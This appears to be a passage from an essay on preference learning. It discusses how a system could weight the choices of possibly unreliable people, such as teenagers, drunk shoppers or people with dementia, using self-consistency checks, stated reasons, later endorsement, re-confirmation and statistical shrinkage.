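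It would be fairer to compare a seventeen-year-old's answers with her own answers at other times. In the earlier example, half of the seventeen-year-olds are reliable and half make 60 per cent of their choices at random. Asked the same question on two different days, a reliable one gives the same answer about 79 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one about 55 per cent of the time. If one of them answers consistently on eight out of ten such questions, the probability that she is reliable rises from 50 to about 80 per cent, and her next choice is worth about 5.1 instead of the 3.3 that her age alone would suggest.

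Self-consistency can't reveal a steady bias, as the girl who always buys expensive acne cream shows. A system could instead ask her for her reasons, as a capacity assessor would. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want his money and think that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he will win because he seems confident. She makes the same move in both cases, but we could tell them apart if we could follow her reasoning. Reasons are imperfect evidence too, since people may not know why they did something or may prefer not to say.

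The system could also check whether a person later endorses a choice. Bernheim explains why regret alone doesn't show that the choice was a mistake. Suppose a woman picks a yellow box over a red one and opens it. If she says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may simply have changed her mind. But if she says she thought the yellow box contained bananas, we learn that she made a mistake. Bernheim also doubts that the later view is always wiser. People planning ahead may think they should work more, but people looking back on their lives tend to regret having worked too hard. Asking soon after the choice, before the outcome is known, would avoid some of these problems.

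The best check on a drunk person's choice is often to offer it again when they are sober. Suppose a man orders a sofa at midnight, when 60 per cent of his choices are random, and the shop asks him to confirm at noon. Once we have his answer, the midnight order makes little difference. The probability that he wants the sofa is about 93 per cent if he says yes and about 20 per cent if he says no.

A teenager or a woman with dementia won't be in a better state to choose the next day, but the system can still ask either of them at different times and in different words, without a salesman or a worried relative in the room.

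Individual scores need plenty of data. Huang and colleagues found that most of the raters with very low scores had rated too few answers for the method to judge them properly. A new user has no record, so the system has to start with a guess about her reliability, and a legal category might improve that guess a little. *PEBS* uses shrinkage, a statistical technique that keeps a person's estimate close to the group average when there is little data about her and lets it move away as her record grows. A preference learner could treat a sixteen-year-old in the same way, giving her choices slightly less weight at first because of her age, then full weight if they turn out to be steady. It should also keep separate estimates for different kinds of decision.
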